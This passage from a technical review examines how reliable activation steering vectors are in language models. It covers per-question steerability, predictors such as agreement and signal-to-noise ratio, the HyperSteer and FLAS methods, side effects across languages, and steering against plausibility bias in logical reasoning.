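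| Pairs with A as the positive answer | Steering vector | Activation after steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | (2, 6) | (0.6, 3) |
| 75% | (2, 3) | (0.6, 1.5) |
| 50% | (2, 0) | (0.6, 0) |

The vector in the first row mostly pushes the model toward the letter A, regardless of what option A contains. The letter is a spurious feature of the pairs, and the vector picks it up just as a fine-tuned model would. Tan and colleagues avoided this by randomizing which letter, and where relevant whether "Yes" or "No", went with the behaviour. A developer would have to take the same precaution with any other property that positive answers might share, such as length or tone.

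### Inputs on which steering backfires

Balancing the letters was not enough. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most of the datasets contain 1,000 questions, written by a language model, about one trait or behaviour, such as an interest in science or a willingness to accept new goals. They measured the log-odds of the positive answer over the negative one (the difference between their logits) at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope the steerability. Like the push that Yao and colleagues measure, the slope shows an effect even when the model's answer stays the same.

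Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. In every dataset, the vector made the behaviour less likely on some questions (a negative slope), and in several datasets it did so on almost half. A dataset's average steerability would not show how many such questions it contains.

The answer format explained much of this variation in some datasets and little in others. Vectors tended to work better when "Yes" was the positive answer. The letters A and B showed no such general pattern, but in individual datasets vectors worked much better with one letter than the other. For example, the vector for accepting a neutral new goal worked better when the positive answer was B, and one for self-awareness worked better when it was A.

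Such a preference can make steering backfire on half the questions. Suppose each unit of λ raises the log-odds of the behaviour by 0.5 and the log-odds of the letter A by 0.8. The slope is then 1.3 when A is the positive answer and −0.3 when B is. The average slope is still 0.5, so the vector appears to work.

Balanced pairs can produce such a vector because the letter's effect cancels only if it is equal in every prompt. In the two-number example, suppose the letter contributes ±3 in pairs where A is positive but only ±2 in the others. The differences are (2, 6) and (2, −4), and their average, (2, 1), still favours A. Later layers might also turn a vector with no letter component into a preference for one letter.

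### Changed prompts

Tan and colleagues then added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans," either before the question or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. They applied a vector built under different conditions. Vectors that worked well in the original setting tended to work well in the new one, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. This correlation doesn't measure how much of the effect survives, since halving every slope would leave it unchanged. On average, the vectors were less effective under the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen.

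The vectors also tended to transfer less well when the added sentence had a larger effect on the unsteered model. This relation was weak (correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but it is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model toward something it would not otherwise do. Steerability also depended more on the behaviour than on the model. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769 in the original setting.

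### Predicting which vectors will work

Later work looks for the cause in the activations used to build the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested 36 of these behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

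Braun's first predictor is the agreement among the individual differences, measured as the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector. In the balanced two-number example, each difference has a length of about 6.3, but their average, the steering vector, has a length of only 2 because the letter parts cancel, so the cosine is 2/6.3, or about 0.32. Lengths varied little within each of Braun's datasets, so agreement can be estimated from the same ratio. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an agreement of roughly 0.5. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, which implies an agreement of less than 0.25.

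The second predictor is how well the activations for positive and negative answers separate along the steering vector. With m₊ and m₋ for the average positions of the two groups along it, and s₊ and s₋ for their standard deviations,

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)).

When d′ is small, the two clusters overlap. Both measures were significantly correlated with average steerability and with the share of questions on which steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction.

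Even for the least steerable behaviours, a linear classifier could separate the clusters along a direction other than the steering vector. This does not show that the model represents the behaviour clearly and the steering vector misses it, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each. With that many dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups of that size.

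Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on 38 datasets and six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two clusters. Across all combinations of dataset and layer, its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 depending on the model, compared with 0.63 to 0.82 for agreement. After controlling for differences between datasets, the correlation was 0.74 for the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.65 for agreement, so both measures can also help a developer choose a layer.

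Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial activations with a known true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. This suggests that the ratio predicts steerability because it is higher when the vector is closer to the true direction.

Vector length could explain part of the relation between steerability and signal-to-noise ratio. Steerability is the effect per unit of λ, and if λ multiplies the vector at its original length, a longer vector moves the activations further. A longer vector also raises the signal-to-noise ratio, so the two could rise together even if longer vectors were no more accurate. But length can't fully explain Braun's results, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change whether a small step along it moves the model's answer to a question in the right direction.

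Raising the agreement also doesn't necessarily improve a vector. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which included an instruction or worked examples that called for the behaviour. These additions raised the agreement considerably, probably because every difference contained the effect of the same added text. Yet no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others, and steering still shifted the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions. Vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, and still perform about equally well. The predictors are therefore useful for deciding which behaviours to steer but may mislead someone who is choosing between prompts.

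*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines how a model responds to an added steering vector. Along some directions, which the paper calls sharp, a tiny change in the vector can have a large, erratic effect that depends on the input. In three model families, steering along these directions reversed the intended behaviour for 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the task and conditions. An ordinary steering vector that lies partly along a sharp direction could therefore fail on many inputs, even if it also contains the right direction.

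### Producing an intervention from a description

None of these vectors can help with a behaviour for which no one has collected pairs. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training a second language model to turn a description, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", into a steering vector. In the best version, the second model also receives the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, so the vector differs from one prompt to the next. The only training signal is how well the steered model predicts example responses that show the concept.

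The descriptions and examples come from AxBench, a benchmark for steering with about 16,000 training concepts. GPT-4o-mini scores each response from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept (C), answers the user's request (I) and reads fluently (F). The final score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent response that expresses the concept fully but only partly answers the request gets 3/(½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5, and one that ignores the request altogether gets 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by filling every answer with the concept.

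The table shows average scores for two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. For the trained methods, "seen" concepts appeared in training, but with different user prompts. The mean-difference method is an ordinary steering vector, and ReFT-r1 trains a direction for each concept. FLAS is a later method.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
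| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, full version | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

HyperSteer scored 18% lower on unseen concepts than on those it had trained on with the smaller model, and 14% lower with the larger one. Prompting, which involves no training on either set, did slightly better on the unseen concepts, so they were not harder. HyperSteer still did better on unseen concepts than ReFT-r1 did on concepts it had trained on, but it fell behind prompting, which requires only a description of the concept.

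HyperSteer's score on unseen concepts grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts, from 10 up to all 16,000, so going from 1,000 concepts to 10,000 adds only about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Lamb and colleagues trained their BBQ models on only six social attributes, but those models start with an advantage because they can already interpret a feature's name in a prompt, whereas HyperSteer must learn to translate a description into activations.

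FLAS, which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaces the single addition with several small steps. A trained network v reads the current activation h, the time t and the description c, and gives the direction of the next step:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c), for k = 0, …, N − 1.

T sets the strength and N the number of steps. If v depended only on the description, the steps would add up to T·v(c), an ordinary steering vector with λ = T. Because v also depends on the activation, the path can curve and differ between tokens. With the 2-billion-parameter model, the score on unseen concepts was 0.837 with one step, 1.015 with three and 1.020 with ten, so using more than three steps added little.

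On the smaller model, FLAS did much better than prompting on unseen concepts. On the larger one, it led by only 0.022, which may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the smaller model's score was about ±0.046. Prompting gains more from a larger model, which follows instructions better. FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to overtake prompting on the smaller model, and its score was still rising at 16,000.

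The unseen concepts and the training concepts come from the same list of labels for features that an automated method found inside Gemma 2. As with BBQ's held-out attributes, success shows transfer to new concepts of the same kind as the training ones.

### Side effects and other languages

AxBench measures damage only by checking whether responses stay relevant and fluent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using a wider set of tests that also cover knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. In general, the more strongly a method made a model express a concept, the more it damaged the model's other abilities. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the better of two prompting methods without also doing more damage overall. This comparison gives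 equal weight to eleven kinds of damage, so a developer who cares about only some of them might rank the methods differently.

Yang and colleagues also tested new prompts by switching from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how the smaller model's results changed relative to the unsteered model in the same language, first in English and then averaged over the other four. Retention is the share of the overall improvement in English that remained in the other languages. A-PSR applies a learned direction in every layer, with a strength that varies between tokens, and LoRA changes the model's weights.

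| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.92 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.46 |
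| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 0.43 |

HyperSteer and the mean-difference vector still made the model express the concept in other languages, but the answers were much less relevant and fluent. FLAS lost more than half of its effect on the concept itself on prompts in other languages, even though it had scored high on unseen concepts. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to FLAS, because Yang and colleagues trained on 500 concepts, while its best results came from training on 16,000. They also chose each method's strength by its score on the English prompts, which could slightly favour English. A-PSR shows that an activation method can transfer across languages about as well as fine-tuning does.

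### Expressing a concept and ignoring an input feature

All of these scores measure whether a concept appears in the response. A judge can check a single answer for C++ syntax, but testing whether a model has ignored the genre of a text requires a counterfactual edit. A vector that keeps legal language out of a model's answers could still leave the model as likely as before to label legal texts as contradictions.

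An ordinary steering vector is also poorly suited to making a model ignore a feature. Unlike the erasure that Karvonen and Marks used, it leaves the difference between two versions of a text in place. If the rest of the network were linear, the vector would shift the log-odds for both versions equally, and the effect of genre would not change. The later layers of a real network are nonlinear, so the vector might change how they use genre, but nothing in its construction ensures this. HyperSteer and FLAS can respond differently to the two versions, so they could in principle learn to cancel the difference, but their training examples don't require this.

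Few experiments directly test whether steering can make a model ignore an input feature. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. The models judged whether an argument is logically valid, and the spurious feature was whether its content is plausible. For example, "All apples are edible fruits. All apples are fruits. All edible fruits are fruits." is invalid, although every sentence in it is true. The steering vector is the average activation on arguments that a model judged correctly minus the average on those where plausibility misled it. The table shows accuracy and the content effect, a measure of how much accuracy depends on plausibility, without steering and at the best steering strength between −3 and 3.

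| Model | Accuracy (%) | Content effect | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8 → 77.8 | 17.5 → 17.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3 → 74.1 | 32.4 → 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.7 → 77.8 | 14.4 → 12.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3 → 85.3 | 7.1 → 7.1 | 0 |
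| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 | −1.5 |

Steering reduced the content effect in six of the eight models, sometimes by a lot, but these models may still have relied on plausibility. For two of the six, the best steering strength was negative, so subtracting a vector meant to promote correct judgements worked better than adding it. Valentino and colleagues also found that the sign of the strength controlled whether accuracy improved on valid or on invalid arguments. Both findings would make sense if the vector mainly shifted a model toward answering "valid" or toward answering "invalid", whatever the argument.

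Such a shift can remove the content effect without making the model rely less on content. Suppose a model's log-odds of "valid" start at 1, then rise by 2 if the argument is valid and fall by 2 if it isn't, and rise by 1.5 if the content is plausible and fall by 1.5 if it isn't. The table shows the log-odds for each kind of argument before and after a vector lowers them all by 1. The model answers "valid" when the log-odds are positive.

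| Argument | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Valid, implausible | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Invalid, plausible | 0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 |
| Invalid, implausible | −2.5 | −3.5 |

After steering, the model gets every answer right, so its accuracy no longer depends on plausibility. But plausibility still changes the log-odds by 3, as it did before steering, so it would mislead the model again on an argument whose logic was slightly harder to follow.

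For models that a fixed vector did not help, Valentino and colleagues chose whether to add or subtract the vector separately for each argument. They compared the argument's activation with stored activations from labelled arguments and chose according to whether most of the nearest ones were valid. This raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. But the method predicts the right answer first, then steers the model based on that prediction. The improvement may show only that the activations contain enough information to judge validity, so the natural comparison is between the steered model's accuracy and the accuracy of using the nearest-neighbour prediction as the answer.

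*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a different vector, a direction for validity minus one for plausibility. It used a strength of 1.5 for every model, chosen by a search on two of them, which is a stricter test than choosing the best strength for each model. In many cases the content effect fell to near zero and accuracy rose. This vector also adds the same amount to every activation, so finding out whether the models relied less on plausibility would still require comparing the log-odds for plausible and implausible versions of the same argument.

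Both experiments build a vector for plausibility and test it on plausibility. Valentino and colleagues found that their vectors carried over partly to other reasoning tasks, with differences between models, but they did not test the vectors on new features. One could do so by training a network like HyperSteer on descriptions such as "ignore the genre" or "ignore the author's gender". Training would use pairs of texts that differ only in the named feature and penalise any difference in the steered model's log-odds. The network would then have to produce an intervention for a feature that was not named in training, and could be compared with a focus-tuned model given the same name in its prompt.
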